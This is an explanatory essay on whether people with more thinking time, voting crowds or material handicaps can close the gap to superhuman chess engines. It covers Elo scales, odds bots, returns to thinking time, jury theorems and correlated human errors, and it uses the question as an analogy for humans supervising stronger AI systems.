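# Can many people with unlimited time match a superhuman game engine?

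## The question and the size of the gap

For about twenty years, the best chess programs, called engines, have been too strong for any human player. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost one to Deep Fritz in 2006, and after that champions largely stopped playing engines on even terms. In Go, a board game with far more possible moves per turn, the best humans remained stronger than programs until 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol.

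In each of those matches, one person had a few minutes per move and nobody to consult. How much of the result was due to those conditions? The human side could instead have days to think about each move, thousands of players pooling their judgment, or an engine to check ideas before committing to them.

Time, numbers and engine help are separate resources, but the available evidence tends to mix their effects. In correspondence chess, where a game lasts months and each move can take days, the international federation (ICCF) allows engines, so a good result reflects both time and engine help. A crowd that votes on one move a day has numbers and time, but some voters probably use engines even if the rules forbid it. "Unaided" play here means play without engines, however long people think and however many take part.

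The answer matters beyond games because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at some kind of task. Such a supervisor is roughly in the position of a club player who has to judge whether an engine's move is sound. The player can't out-calculate the engine but may have a week, a team and other machines. If those close most of the gap, supervisors can do much of the job through ordinary diligence. If they don't, supervisors need cleverer methods, which research on scalable oversight tries to develop (ways for weaker supervisors to reliably judge the work of stronger systems). Chess and Go are convenient test cases because players' strength is measurable and games have clear results.

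### How an engine chooses a move

An engine combines search with evaluation. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by listing the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. A typical middlegame position has thirty or forty legal moves, and the number of lines multiplies with every turn, so the program cannot follow the tree to the end of the game. It stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, which gives each position a number that is positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. It then passes these numbers back up the tree, keeping the highest where White is to move and the lowest where Black is.

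Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black has one reply that leads to +3.0 and another that leads to −1.0. After the second, Black's replies lead to +0.3 and +0.2. The first move is worth −1.0, because Black will choose the reply that is worse for White. The second is worth +0.2, so the engine plays it. This calculation assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply.

Real engines are fast, and they skip branches that cannot change the result. Pohl (2026), who keeps an independent engine rating list, measured about 600,000 positions a second for Stockfish 17 on a single thread of a notebook computer that was running 26 games at once. Stockfish is a free, volunteer-developed engine at or near the top of most rating lists. It evaluates positions with a compact neural network. For the newest version, Stockfish 19, the Stockfish team trained that network on hundreds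 of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela, the best-known rival design, uses a much larger network that also suggests which moves to examine, and it searches far fewer positions.

Engines traditionally report their evaluations in pawns. The usual count makes a knight or bishop worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, and an evaluation of +1.0 used to mean that White's combined advantages were worth about one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers changed the unit in late 2022. An evaluation of +1.0 now means that the side ahead should win half its games against an equally strong opponent and draw nearly all the rest. This probability applies to games between engines, so a club player who reaches +1.0 against Stockfish should not expect to win.

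### Two rating lists with no common zero

The usual measure of the gap is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that players gain or lose with their results. Its meaning lies entirely in differences. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For 400 points it is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and for 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. In a hundred games, the weaker player therefore scores about 24 points at a gap of 200, 9 at 400 and 1 at 800. That 1 point could be one win or two draws, since the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

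ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reports the highest-rated human players on the December 2026 list from FIDE, the international chess federation. Magnus Carlsen leads with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind.

Engines have several rating lists rather than a single one. Groups of enthusiasts run thousands of games between programs and publish the results, each using its own hardware, time limits and starting positions. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reports one group's results, and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports another's. CCRL (2026) also publishes a list for blitz (games of a few minutes a side), and the Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish at three speeds.

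| List | Stockfish version | Conditions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | 18 | 8 seconds a side, plus a little per move | 3553 |
| Schüle | 18 | 10 minutes a side plus 5 seconds per move | 3612 |
| Computer Chess Index | 18 | 2 min 24 s a side, plus about a second per move | 3665 |
| CCRL | 17.1, on eight processors | 2 minutes a side plus 1 second per move | 3792 |
| Pohl | 17.1 | 3 minutes a side plus 1 second, lopsided openings | 3854 |
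| Banks | 18 | Fischer Random chess (shuffled starting squares) | 4093 |

Stockfish 19 is stronger again, by up to 44 points over version 18 in the developers' own tests.

Subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from one of these engine ratings is not a valid way to measure the gap, because human ratings rest on games between humans, engine ratings rest on games between engines, and humans and engines now almost never play each other. The subtraction gives 808 points with Schüle's figure, which predicts that Carlsen would score about one point in 106 games, and 988 points with CCRL's blitz figure, which predicts about one in 296. Adding 500 to every engine's rating would leave every prediction about engine games unchanged, so someone has to set the scale's level by hand. Pohl fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854, holds that no "realistic" human figure exists for superhuman engines, and calls the unit "Celo",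 for computer Elo, to discourage the comparison. Lichess, a free chess server, similarly warns users about comparing ratings even between human sites, because the rating systems and pools of players differ.

The scales may differ in the size of a point as well as in their zero. In the TalkChess forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos, a regular there, offered a rule of thumb that the two scales meet at 2800 and that each CCRL point above that is worth about 0.7 of a FIDE point. Laskos then conceded that the factor might be 0.4 or 0.5 for the top engines. A factor of 0.7 converts Stockfish 17.1's blitz rating of 3792 to near 3500 on the human scale, while the lower factors put it between about 3200 and 3300.

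Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, thinks the meeting point is lower and engines are better than such conversions imply. He argues from old matches in his contributions to *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019). Deep Fritz 10, rated 2830 on the CCRL list, beat Kramnik in 2006 even though Kramnik had a copy to practise against for months and could see the program's opening book during the game. Kaufman would also shrink the rating differences between engines on CCRL's slower list by about 15% instead of 30%, because CCRL's statistical method already compresses them.

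Kaufman also reports that Nakamura, among the best blitz players in the world, took one point from about 20 blitz games against Komodo at full strength on a single processor thread, with no endgame tables and a limited opening book. A 5% score corresponds to a gap of about 510 points, and Kaufman put the engine at about 3400 on FIDE's blitz scale. The sample is so small that half a point fewer would have made the gap about 640, and one point more would have made it about 380. The games also date from 2019 or before, and at its longest time limit the Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18 about 270 points above the version of late 2018. It is safe to say that the gap is several hundred points, but games without a handicap can hardly show whether it is 600 or 1,000, because the formula estimates the gap from the player's score, and the player almost never scores.

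### What an engine can give away

Material handicaps get round this. Take pieces off the engine's side until people start to win, and the results become informative again.

Stockfish is the obvious engine for a test with a material handicap, but it is a poor choice. One player rated around 2100 on Lichess started a rook ahead and beat Stockfish 16 at the first attempt. This is probably because of how the engine searches. When it starts far behind, every line loses against the best replies, so it has little basis for preferring a line in which a person is likely to go wrong. Positions with a piece missing from the first move are also unlike most of the network's training data, though people disagree about how much that matters, since a search visits many lopsided positions anyway.

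Volunteers around the Leela project therefore built versions for odds play. By one commenter's account, they trained the networks against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human moves. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes a bot that is tuned for the "trickiest" move and avoids trading pieces for as long as it can. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the bots have played over a million games on Lichess, and Leela started without its queen in about 698,000 of them.

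Between two humans of similar strength, a player who started without a queen would lose. Yet in games of three minutes plus two seconds per move, a human needs a FIDE rating of around 2350, higher than that of nearly everyone who plays chess, to score evenly against Leela playing without its queen. Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world, lost a four-game blitz match to it 3–1 and blamed playing too fast. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that in bullet, where each side has a minute or two for the whole game, the highest human score Kaufman could find over at least ten games was almost 35%.

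The best-documented test, which Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), used a smaller handicap. Leela played White without its queen and its opponent played without one knight, which left Leela about six pawns down. Kaufman, who runs the bots on home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating over 2500 who came out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At three minutes a side, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, and its opponents included a grandmaster and several international masters (the title below grandmaster). Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and players of that class played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, was behind after the first day but eventually won the prize by 20 points to 14. Felix Xie, an international master,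 lost by 25 points to 32, and nobody else got near an even score.

From those slower games Kaufman calculated performance ratings for the bot of about 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. The ratings span 454 points, even though they come from the same games, because the scales differ. By these ratings, Leela minus six pawns plays blitz at about the level of a grandmaster. Wins against it took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead.

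A large enough handicap does let a human win. LeelaPieceOdds, another of the bots, offers fourteen handicaps, from playing without its two knights to playing without its queen and both rooks. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, charts human results at each. One reader, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess, replied that they had beaten the bot on about the ninth try when it started without its bishops and knights, a handicap worth twelve pawns. The reader won mostly by trading pieces until Leela had too few left to cause problems.

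All these numbers probably overstate the machine's strength. Leela moves quickly, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people copy its pace and play worse than they would against a human. The Leela team's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* notes that extra time helps the side with the extra material much more than the side giving it, so any player strong enough to win at slow speeds has a "fair" time limit at which the match is level. The team expected that limit to be in the blitz range for strong grandmasters a knight up. Kaufman also expects the bot's results to get worse with every added minute. The next section covers how thinking time affects even games.

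### The draw margin

The evidence so far is about beating an engine. Drawing with one is much easier, because chess has a wide draw margin, meaning that one side can have a considerable advantage and still be unable to win against correct defence. The starting position is almost certainly a draw with correct play, though no one has proved this. White's first move is worth perhaps a quarter of a pawn, and a defender can make several slightly inferior moves and still draw, as long as they don't add up to a losing position.

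Engine games show how wide the range is. On CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, the top six engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games. To get more decisive results, Pohl starts every game from an opening that engines evaluate at more than a pawn in White's favour, and each engine plays both sides. Across 120,000 such games, White won 49.7% and Black won 0.8%, but 49.5% were still drawn despite Black's disadvantage.

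In chess, a player facing a much stronger opponent can aim for a draw instead of a win. A player who draws nine games in ten and loses the other scores 45%, which corresponds to a gap of just 35 points under the Elo formula, even if the opponent understands the game far better. "Matching" an engine can therefore mean either holding it to a draw or playing as well as it does. A team that draws a game against Stockfish has shown that it can avoid serious mistakes for one game, which is a real achievement but falls well short of playing as well as Stockfish. Go games normally can't end in a draw, because White's compensation for moving second includes half a point.

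Two further facts about endgames affect how far an engine's evaluation can be trusted. Once few enough pieces remain, an endgame tablebase can replace the evaluation. This is a computed table that gives the true result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, seven in the sets that most engines use. With more pieces on the board, even a large evaluation can be wrong. In a fortress, the weaker side has an arrangement that the stronger side cannot break, whatever the material count. The simplest example has a lone king in the corner against a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board. If the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, it can never drive the king out, and the game is a draw despite four pawns' worth of extra material. Tablebases settle that case, but in a crowded position an engine may keep showing an advantage of several pawns until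 the game ends, while a person who sees that neither side can make progress knows it is a draw.

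## What extra thinking time buys people and engines

People play better chess when they have more time. How much that helps against an engine depends on how many rating points each doubling of thinking time adds, and on whether the gains continue when players have days per move instead of minutes. Researchers have measured the effect fairly well between a few seconds and a few minutes per move. Correspondence players take far longer, but the evidence from their games is much less precise.

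### Why fast and slow ratings don't settle it

FIDE publishes separate ratings for classical chess (roughly two hours or more a side), rapid and blitz. Subtracting a player's rating on one list from their rating on another doesn't measure the effect of time because, as with the engine lists, ratings can only be compared within a list. If everyone played 300 points worse at blitz, the blitz list would look just like the classical one, and a player rated 2700 on both would seem to lose nothing by playing faster.

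*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined three samples of blitz tournaments. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although the players had less than 5% of their normal time. Fast recognition of familiar patterns therefore seems to explain much of the difference between strong and weaker players. Extra time may still help a lot, because two players can both play much worse in blitz without changing which of them is stronger.

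Two other methods come closer to measuring the effect of thinking time. A researcher can have an engine score every move, which puts fast and slow play on the same scale, or can look at games in which one side had less time than the other.

### Errors at different speeds

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a program to count blunders in rapid and classical games between the same top grandmasters. The rapid games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where players spent less than 30 seconds a move. In the classical games, they spent about three minutes. The study generally counted a move as a blunder if the program evaluated it at least 1.5 pawns below its own best choice. The players made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 5.02 in classical games.

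Researchers disagree about whether that is a big difference. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), Gobet replied that a sixfold cut in time had increased blunders by only 36.5%. Gobet argued that if players chose their moves mainly by searching through variations, losing five-sixths of the search should have increased blunders more. Gobet also objected that such a program detects only gross mistakes, whereas top players probably lose more often because small mistakes add up.

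Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared classical and blitz games from the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands, which held both events in 1998 and 1999. Twenty grandmasters played in both, giving 104 pairs of games in which the same two people met once at about three minutes a move and once at about 7.5 seconds. They ran the games through the engine Fritz 9 and added up every loss in evaluation, however small. Players gave away an average of 0.20 pawns per scored move in classical games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 did worse in blitz. Even the winners of blitz games gave away 0.29 pawns a move, compared with 0.13 or less for players who drew classical games.

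Going from 7.5 seconds to three minutes is about 4.6 doublings of thinking time, and each doubling cut the average error by about 13%. As an illustration, if the same rate held up to a full day of thought, about nine more doublings, the average error would drop to about 0.06 pawns a move, and 40 such moves would still give away more than two pawns. Fritz 9, which was used to measure the errors, is weak by current standards and probably missed some of them.

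Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that, within a single game, the longer a player spent on a move, the less likely it was to be the engine's first choice. In classical games, each extra minute went with a drop of about two percentage points, probably because people stop to think when the position is hard. Time left on the clock is probably a better guide to how much extra time helps, and players with more time left were more likely to find the best move. Each extra minute left went with a rise in that chance of about 2.2 percentage points in blitz, 0.6 in rapid and 0.08 in classical chess. A minute is a far larger share of a blitz player's clock, so this is roughly what we would expect if each doubling of time added a similar amount. These are only correlations, and the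 blitz figure is imprecise.

In an experiment by Moxley and colleagues (2012), as Vidulich and Tsang describe it, players had five minutes for each tactical position and thought aloud while they looked for the best move. On average, the move they settled on was better than the first one they had mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger group, with an average rating of 2194, kept their first idea only 22% of the time in difficult positions, compared with 73% in easy ones. A more recent experiment by Raab et al. found intuitive choices no worse than deliberate ones, though players were vulnerable in tactical positions when short of time. The two results are easier to reconcile if extra time helps mainly where there is something concrete to calculate.

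If strong players relied mostly on recognition, time pressure should hurt them less than it hurts weak players. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas set out to test this in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007). According to ez4u (2011), in the Go forum thread *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, they found that players blundered more in blitz and that the relative increase was larger among stronger players, because weaker players blunder often at any speed.

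### Rating points per doubling

In a simultaneous display, one strong player takes on several opponents at once and has less time for each. Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) examines Kasparov's simultaneous matches against national teams of four to eight players. His results corresponded to a rating of 2646, compared with 2750 in ordinary games. Gobet later added four more matches and found a median of 2682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points.

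Gobet and Simon considered this a slight loss. Van Harreveld and colleagues pointed out that a fall to 2646 would have dropped the world's best player to about 60th place. However, the loss is small for each halving of thinking time. Playing six opponents left Kasparov about a sixth of the usual time for each move, which is 2.6 halvings, so he lost somewhere between 26 and 40 points per halving.

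An unsigned amateur paper, *Analysis by Rybka 3 14ply*, gives a much higher figure of about 120 points per doubling of time. It uses eight displays with clocks, given by Tal, Fischer, Kasparov, Kramnik and Kasimdzhanov, with time odds from two to one up to eight to one. The masters performed 252 points below their own ratings on average, and the loss in individual displays ranged from 74 to 212 points per doubling. Some of these gaps are probably too wide, because the paper rates Kasparov at 2865 in 1992, above his official peak of 2851 in 1999. Switching between boards also burdens the master, so the loss isn't due to time alone.

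Online play offers far more games. In some Lichess tournaments, players can "berserk", giving up half their clock for the chance of an extra tournament point. One analysis on Lichess estimates that a player who berserks in a game of four minutes plus two seconds a move plays 156 points below their rating, and would play about 343 points below it with a quarter of the time. But another analysis on Lichess found that most groups of players won about 40% of their berserked games against opponents with similar ratings, which implies a loss of at most 70 points. Neither analysis isolates the effect of halving the time, because players choose when to berserk and berserking usually also cancels the seconds added per move. At these speeds, players also spend some of their time moving the mouse.

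Estimates for people range from under 30 points per doubling of thinking time to more than 150, and the highest come from very fast games. Fifty is a reasonable round number for play at a few minutes a move. All the estimates come from comparisons at tournament speed or faster. Going from three minutes a move to a whole day adds almost nine more doublings, whose effect nobody has measured in this way.

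### What engines gain from time

Engines also gain rating points with each doubling of thinking time. The gain goes by doublings because every extra half-move of search depth multiplies the number of positions to examine. If the engine prunes so well that each extra half-move only doubles the work, doubling the time adds one half-move, whether the search goes from 10 to 11 or from 30 to 31. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found the same relationship in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, where steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power.

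Later half-moves are worth less than earlier ones. In the TalkChess thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a contributor compared versions of the engine Komodo at several speeds. Going from 1.5 to 3 seconds a move added about 90 points on average, and going from 15 to 30 seconds added about 70. Another contributor replied with a formula that comes close to both figures, giving 94 and 67 points:

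gain from one doubling = 100 × t^(−0.15)

Here t is the time per move, in seconds, on one processor core that was modern at the time. At 40 moves in two hours, t is 180 and doubling it adds 46 points. Under this formula, each doubling adds about 10% less than the one before. Draws probably explain part of the decline, since an engine that looks deeper can win few extra games against an opponent that already holds most positions to a draw.

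The best current engines may gain even less. The Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18 only 112 points higher at 2 minutes 24 seconds a side than at 8 seconds. If the two ratings are on the same scale, which is uncertain, that is about 27 points per doubling of time.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment on a closely related problem. Christiano wanted to know how easily people can improve algorithms and software, and chess engines have an unusually long and well-measured history. One version of the experiment would measure how much more computing power an old engine needs to match a new one. The old engine would be much like a person with days per move, since both would use extra time to make up for a worse method.

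*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes how a modern engine plays with less computing power. Stockfish 8 rated about 3400 under tournament conditions and still about 3000 with the power of an ordinary 1997 computer. By the same estimate, it would have played at Kasparov's level on a computer sold in 1994. A current computer probably does in a few seconds what those machines did in three minutes, so an engine that keeps playing quickly while the human takes longer loses only a small part of its advantage.

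### How long would 800 points take?

Suppose a person is 800 points behind an engine and gains 50 points with every doubling of their thinking time, while the engine's time stays the same. Closing the gap takes 800 / 50 = 16 doublings, which multiply the time by 2^16, or 65,536. A person who starts from three minutes a move would then need 196,608 minutes, or about 136 days of continuous thought, for each move. A 40-move game would take about 15 years, or 45 years at eight hours of thinking a day.

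The answer depends heavily on the starting figure and on whether the gain per doubling stays constant, so the table varies both. In the last column, each doubling adds 10% less than the previous one, roughly as in the Komodo formula.

| Gain from the first doubling | Time per move needed, constant gains | Time per move needed, gains falling by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 136 days | never |
| 100 points | 13 hours | 83 days |
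| 120 points | 5 hours | 3 days |

The "never" is there because gains of 50, 45, 40.5 and so on never total more than 500 points. Closing the same 800-point gap could therefore take an afternoon or be impossible, depending on numbers that the available studies don't establish precisely.

The table also favors the person, because the engine gets no extra time. If the engine gets 136 days a move too, the Komodo formula adds about 375 points to its strength. A person who had actually gained 800 points would then still be 375 behind. Nobody has tested the formula with anywhere near that much time, but more time almost certainly makes the engine stronger.

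People's returns from extra thinking time almost certainly diminish too, perhaps faster than an engine's. Gobet argues that computers can make up for missing knowledge by searching more, but people can't, because the tree of possible moves is too large and their capacity for processing information is too small. A person considers the few moves that experience suggests. More time lets them follow those moves further and check them again, but it may not help if the right move never occurs to them.

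In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class players identified promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, but didn't consider many more moves. According to Gobet, de Groot thought that Max Euwe, a former world champion, had understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur had after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long, or 7.5 doublings.

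Memory may be a smaller obstacle in correspondence chess, where players can move the pieces on a second board, write down variations and come back the next day. Some evidence suggests that grandmasters need this help less than one might think. Chabris and Hearst also looked at blindfold games, in which the players couldn't see the position, at about the same speed as the rapid games. The grandmasters made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves, not reliably different from the 6.85 they made with the board in view. Gobet cautions that they may have played more safely when they couldn't see the board.

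### Unaided correspondence chess

Before engines were strong, correspondence chess showed what people could do with days to think about each move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, writes that players then relied mainly on printed books. When he recently ran cherished correspondence games from that period through neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

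Edwards gives no count and doesn't define a serious error. The result is also partly to be expected, because if chess is a draw with correct play, a player can win only if the opponent makes a losing mistake, and cherished games are probably wins. Still, Edwards writes of chagrin, which suggests that a good share of the mistakes were the winner's.

The same logic applies to old tournament results. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, which finished in 1968, with 12 more wins than losses in 16 games. So in at least 12 of those games, a finalist with days for each move made an error big enough to lose to another human. Edwards won a North American invitational with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996, when publicly available engines were still too weak to matter much. These players lost to each other despite the wide draw margin, so their successors would probably lose at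 least some games to Stockfish.

Someone who tried this today would probably play better than earlier players did. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2026) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players in *Computers and chess masters* and found that the quality of those decisions had improved mostly steadily over four decades. A modern player has also learned from engines, even if none is running during the game.

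For some years, a person without an engine could also compete against people who had one. In an article on an ICCF site, the Norwegian player Hans Olav Lahlum describes qualifying for a world championship semifinal without using a program. Lahlum won two master-level groups on the way, in 1993–94 and 2001, and wrote that by then a great majority of correspondence players used some kind of chess software. In one game, Lahlum sacrificed pawns to attack a king stuck in the centre and needed a year to find a decisive continuation. Lahlum consulted Fritz only after the opponent had resigned, and it repeatedly underrated the attack until it reached the concrete tactics.

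Lahlum thought that the main strength of programs was calculating short variations quickly and exactly, and that this mattered less as the time limit lengthened. Engines would therefore overtake people much later in correspondence chess than in blitz, even if the people had no help. This seems a fair description of programs around 2001, but one player's semifinal place is weak evidence about unaided players in general, and some of Lahlum's opponents presumably had no engine either. Three years after the article first appeared, Lahlum tried using Fritz for advice in a team tournament and earned a first norm (a qualifying result) for the international master title.

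### Slow games against engines

Most direct contests between people and engines at different speeds date from the years when the two were close in strength. Harding (2003), in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, ranked the speeds by how well people did. The machine was already "king" in blitz with a fixed time, partly because the human lost time moving the pieces. A few extra seconds per move, or a rapid game, gave the human at least some chance. With two hours or more a side, a grandmaster had a fair chance. The three most recent big matches, Kramnik against Deep Fritz in 2002 and Kasparov against Deep Junior and X3D Fritz in 2003, had all been drawn. Harding wrote that with days per move, a skilful person was still definitely stronger.

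In 2000, the Dutch grandmaster Loek van Wely played Fritz at two of these speeds. At the Dutch championship, he beat it in 25 moves by slowly building up an attack and leaving it no counterplay. Later that year, with 25 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move, he lost a four-game match to Fritz 6 by 3–1, drawing two games. These results fit Harding's ranking, though five games are too few to prove much.

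Harding's claim about correspondence chess has weaker support than the claims about faster games. It rests on the argument that a person with days to think can, "at least in theory", analyse more deeply than the computer. The claim is also only partly about unaided thought, because Harding had in mind players who consult opening books and databases and may check their analysis with an engine, as Arno Nickel did in later matches.

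It also doesn't carry over to current engines. In 2003 the best programs and the best people were about level at classical speed, so any advantage from extra days would have put the person ahead. Engines have since gained many hundreds of rating points, all of which extra time would now have to make up. Stephen Ham's correspondence games against Fritz and Nimzo, from around 2000, have the same limitation. A match between a current version of Stockfish and a strong player with days per move and no engine would settle the matter, but no well-known match of this kind exists. Organisers would struggle to hold one because they would have to make sure for months that the player never looked at an engine.

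The earlier numbers allow a rough guess. Three hours per move is about six doublings of tournament thinking time. If the first doubling adds 50 points and each later one adds 10% less than the one before, three hours would add about 230 points. A top player who starts 600 to 1,000 points behind would then score between 1% and 11% against an engine at its normal speed, or about two draws in ten games at best. If the first doubling adds 120 points, the total gain is about 560, and a player who starts 600 points behind would be almost level. Berliner's 12 wins and the errors in Edwards's old games make the 230-point estimate more plausible, because if extra time had made people strong enough to nearly match an engine, they should seldom have lost to one another.

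## How combining many judgments reduces errors, and where it stops

A player who thinks for longer still has blind spots. A group can make up for some of them, because a move that one player overlooks may be obvious to another. The simplest way to pool players' judgments is to vote on every move, and a vote can be much more accurate than any of the voters. The size of the improvement depends on whether the voters make different mistakes or the same ones.

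### Why a majority can beat its members

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out the basic result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than ½. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is wrong reveals nothing about the others. If the number of voters n is odd, the majority is right with probability

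P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. As n grows, P(n) rises towards 1.

Suppose 101 players choose between two moves and each is right 55% of the time. On average, about 55.5 of them vote for the right move, with a standard deviation of 5 votes. The right move loses only if its total falls at least about one standard deviation below average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. A majority of 11 such players would be right 63% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 would be right 99.9% of the time. If each player were right only 45% of the time, voting would lower the accuracy, and the majority of 101 would be right about 16% of the time.

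Chess players have far more than two moves to choose from, and even a good player may find the best one less than half the time, but a vote can still find it. *Multi-agent Team Formation* (Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) cites an extension of the theorem to many options, which only requires each voter to be more likely to choose the best option than any other single option. If each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the best move and at most a 20% chance of choosing any other, the best move will almost certainly get the most votes from a thousand independent voters.

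### Shared mistakes set a ceiling

The argument is weakest in assuming that voters make mistakes independently. Players who vote in secret don't influence one another, but their mistakes can still be correlated because they have common causes. Dietrich and List (2004) make this objection to Condorcet's jury model in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In a courtroom, misleading evidence misleads every juror at once. Chess voters all look at the same board, and many learned from the same books and engines.

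The 101 players in the earlier example are each right 55% of the time, which could be an average over two kinds of position. In 80% of positions each player is right 65% of the time, and in the other 20%, which contain some trap, each is right only 15% of the time. The vote is then almost always right in the first kind and almost always wrong in the second, so its accuracy is about 80%, whether there are 101 voters or a million.

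If a fraction c of positions fools nearly everyone, adding voters cannot raise accuracy above about 1 − c. This limit applies at every critical move, meaning a move where the wrong choice loses the game. If these positions occur at random and c is 2%, the chance of getting through 40 critical moves without an error is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The chance is about 67% if c is 1% and 13% if c is 5%.

Voting can still help a lot. A player who errs on 10% of critical moves gets through 40 of them without a mistake only 1.5% of the time. If a vote removes every error except those the voters share, which occur on 2% of critical moves, that chance rises to 45%. But if the crowd draws those 45% of games and loses the rest, it scores about 22%, which corresponds to a gap of around 220 Elo points.

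It is hard to say how large c is for strong players, but there is good evidence that people's mistakes cluster. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied endgames with at most six pieces, where tablebases show exactly which moves throw away a win or a draw. The data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments. The share of legal moves that were blunders predicted errors better than the player's rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

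A vote can still find a sound move in a hard position. Anderson and colleagues fitted a simple formula in which amateurs are about 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If 18 of 20 legal moves are blunders, an amateur then blunders 37.5% of the time, so a majority of amateurs still chooses a sound move. A vote fails when one particular blunder attracts more voters than any sound move, and averages over many positions can't show how common that is. A few frequent endgames are more worrying. In these, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones despite having a forced win, so recruiting better voters would make the vote less reliable.

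Middlegames and openings have no tablebase, but people seem to share difficulties there too. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 considers almost exactly level and compared the results of human games with what the players' ratings predicted. Typically one side did about two percentage points better than predicted. The direction and size of the gap in each position largely carried over to a second, entirely separate group of accounts. The side that did worse also spent longer thinking. The effect is small and may partly reflect who chooses to play each opening, but random individual mistakes wouldn't produce it.

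*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) lists some of the suspected causes. People tend to overlook backward moves and moves at the edges of the board, and they follow rules of thumb from chess lessons even when the rules don't apply. Most of the biases tested in the paper also appeared in Maia, the network that imitates human moves, but an aversion to retreating did not.

### A model trained on weak players' games

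The clearest experiment on pooled human chess judgment used language models rather than a vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small models on the written moves of Lichess games, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned to predict how a game would continue without ever seeing a board or the rules.

Such a model assigns a probability to every possible move, and a setting called temperature determines how it uses those probabilities to choose. At temperature 1, it plays each move about as often as the people in the data did, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal imitator can't beat the best of those people this way, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Near temperature zero, it plays the most probable move, which amounts to having the players vote and choosing the move with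 the most votes.

At the lowest temperature, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached roughly 1450 to 1500, so the first was at least 450 points stronger than any player it had learned from. The model trained on players rated below 1500 showed no such gain. In games played by the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. Much of the benefit came from a few positions where a single player might have blundered.

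Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain vanished at 1500 because a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They found that stronger players' choices in common positions were less varied, which fits this explanation. If it is right, much of what separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player is knowledge that the whole group lacks, and voting can't supply it. But all three models ended up at about the same strength, which could also mean that networks of this size that aren't shown the board can't get much beyond 1500.

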